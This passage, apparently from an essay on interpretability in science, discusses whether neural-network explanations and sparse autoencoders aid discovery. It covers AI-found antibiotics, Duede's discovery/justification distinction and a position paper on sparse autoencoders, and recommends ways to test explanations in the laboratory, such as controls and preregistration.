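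Both compounds worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). One of them also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, including a hard-to-treat thigh infection.

This evidence is much better than a match with a database, because the team had excluded familiar structures and whether the bacteria died didn't depend on how plausible the rationale looked. The compounds are still far from being medicines. Wong and Collins say researchers need to test activity against more pathogens and in the presence of proteins from blood serum. Wong also works for a biotechnology company, Integrated Biosciences.

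The explanations' contribution is harder to judge. Predictions alone can lead to new antibiotic candidates, since the same laboratory used a graph neural network to discover one, halicin, in 2020, before it developed the rationale method. A rationale adds a proposed class, so chemists know which part of the molecule to keep while they vary the rest. But they might also have found the class without explaining the network, by looking for the largest piece that several high-scoring compounds share.

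Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the share of tested compounds that were active. Lynn Silver, an outside consultant quoted alongside their summary, thinks the system may well improve on random screening. But a good predictor would do that without any explanations. A test of whether the rationale helps would compare compounds with and without a shared rationale, all with equally high predicted activity. The rationale would have helped if, for example, 10 of 50 compounds with one were active against 4 of 50 without, but not if 7 were active in each group.

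The team used experiments, not the network, to work out how the compounds kill bacteria, and found that they disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane. The network's inputs were chemical structures, with no information about what the molecules bind to. Halicin appears to work in a similar way, according to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, so the compounds are new mainly in their chemical structure. The network had learned which structures go with antibiotic activity well enough to find new compounds, but that is no reason to think the network represents anything about membranes.

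### Where an idea came from and why to believe it

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they establish that it is true. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that not knowing how a network works is mainly a problem for justification. If scientists use a network's output only to choose what to investigate, and then support the resulting idea independently, they don't need to know why the network produced that output.

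Duede's clearest example comes from mathematics. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry is connected to its signature, an algebraic property. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Attributions pointed to three of the measurements as most important. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network or the attributions. Duede adds that the attributions only saved time, because the researchers could have searched through combinations of the inputs instead.

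In another example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUROC of 0.85, while the best existing theory reached 0.583. Without looking inside the network, scientists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation. Duede points out that these quantities were neither inputs nor outputs of the network, so there is no reason to think it represented them explicitly.

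The argument applies well to the antibiotics, where laboratory tests provided the justification. It also means that a successful discovery isn't necessarily evidence that the model learned the mechanism. A network that relies on a correlate of the mechanism may still lead researchers to a real discovery, and the evidence they then gather for it won't show how the network worked.

Separating the discovery of an idea from its test is harder in biology than in mathematics, because biologists can't confirm the idea with a proof. They need new data or an experiment, and they can easily reuse the data that gave them the idea. The Alzheimer's team kept OPTIMA separate when choosing its 11 measures. But it also used the 25 people in OPTIMA to compare several combinations of inputs, so the best combination's score is probably somewhat too high.

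An explanation can be quite unreliable and still be useful for discovery, as long as someone tests its suggestions. If 1% of random candidates are real, researchers need about 100 tests per discovery. An explanation that raises the share to 10% reduces this to about 10 tests, even though about nine in ten of its suggestions are still wrong.

### Are sparse autoencoders better at finding the unknown?

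Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They observe that the best-known negative results come from tasks where someone specifies a concept in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the language model's activity directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than changing an SAE feature. SAEs did well when the task was to find which concepts matter.

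One positive example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE, including topic models and direct prompting of a language model. None of the three biological cases above includes a similar comparison to show whether the explanation did better than a simpler search.

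Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if it isn't new to science. For example, a psychologist knows what surprise is but may not know that it makes people click. Fragment length was unknown in this sense, so the Alzheimer's case is a good example of their proposal but a weaker example of new biology.

Their most useful point is that researchers can discard the SAE once it has suggested a concept. They can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether surprise predicts clicks, so an unreliable feature does little lasting harm. The Alzheimer's team did the equivalent by measuring fragment length directly. The SAE's reliability then matters much less, because researchers no longer have to trust its new features on the grounds that it recovered known ones.

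The direct check works only if someone can name the concept and measure it separately. An unlabelled protein feature may have no description apart from the list of places where it is active. The check also tests only for an association, so something that merely correlates with the concept would pass. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are starting to do better on known concepts as well, and the distinction may become less sharp as methods improve.

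### Rules for testing new features

Few published papers test an explanation in the laboratory. For such tests, Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing targets at random from the whole range of explanation scores, not just the top. The invented example below shows why. Researchers divide 1,000 possible binding sites into three groups by score and test 20 from each.

| Score | Sites in group | Real sites among 20 tested, if the explanation is informative | Real sites among 20 tested, if it is not |
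|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Middle | 300 | 5 | 11 |
| Low | 600 | 1 | 13 |

A laboratory that tested only the high-scoring sites would report 12 successes out of 20 in both situations. Testing the other groups shows whether high-scoring sites are real more often than the rest, and how many real sites the explanation misses. In the informative case, the results suggest about 60 real sites in the high group, 75 in the middle and 30 in the low, so nearly two-thirds of the real sites would be outside the high group.

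Researchers who only want to find a new antibiotic have little reason to spend money on compounds that will probably fail. They could still test mostly top-ranked compounds and a few lower-ranked ones. They should then calculate a separate success rate for each group, because pooling the results would make the explanation look better or worse depending on how they divided the tests.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend two kinds of control. Positive controls are sites that both the model and earlier research consider important. If the experiment finds no effect at these sites, it may not be working, and finding no effect at a new site means little. Negative controls include known functional sites that score low in the explanation. If the experiment confirms that these sites matter, the explanation has missed them.

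Researchers should also register their targets before the experiment and report every result, including failures and unclear ones. If they test 20 useless candidates at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to work. If they then report only that candidate, it will look like a successful prediction. With a registered list of 20, readers could see that about one success is expected by chance.

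Researchers could use databases to run a cheaper prospective test. They could publish a dated list of the labels they expect to be missing, leave the model and the selection rule unchanged, and score the list against later releases of the database. They couldn't adjust the rule to fit the answers, because the answers wouldn't exist yet. Researchers would still need to interpret the results carefully, because curators add labels sooner for well-studied proteins and often rely on sequence similarity themselves, and a prediction that has no label after two years isn't necessarily wrong.

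Using an old release and checking it against the current one would be faster but less reliable, because a language model that describes the features may have been trained on text about the newer labels.

A prospective test of the Alzheimer's result would fix the 11 measures and their weights, then apply them to new patients. It would need about 400 people, 16 times as many as the original sample, to reduce the margin of error from about 0.20 to 0.05, because the width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

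A larger study wouldn't remove a confounder, though, so researchers also need experiments in which the competing explanations predict different results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses, ran them and revised the probability of each hypothesis. For fragment length, researchers could divide each person's blood between two tubes, process one immediately and leave the other standing for several hours. If the delay changed the proxy model's score about as much as Alzheimer's appears to, sample handling could explain the result. If the score hardly changed, they could set that explanation aside and look more closely at the others, such as age and general health.
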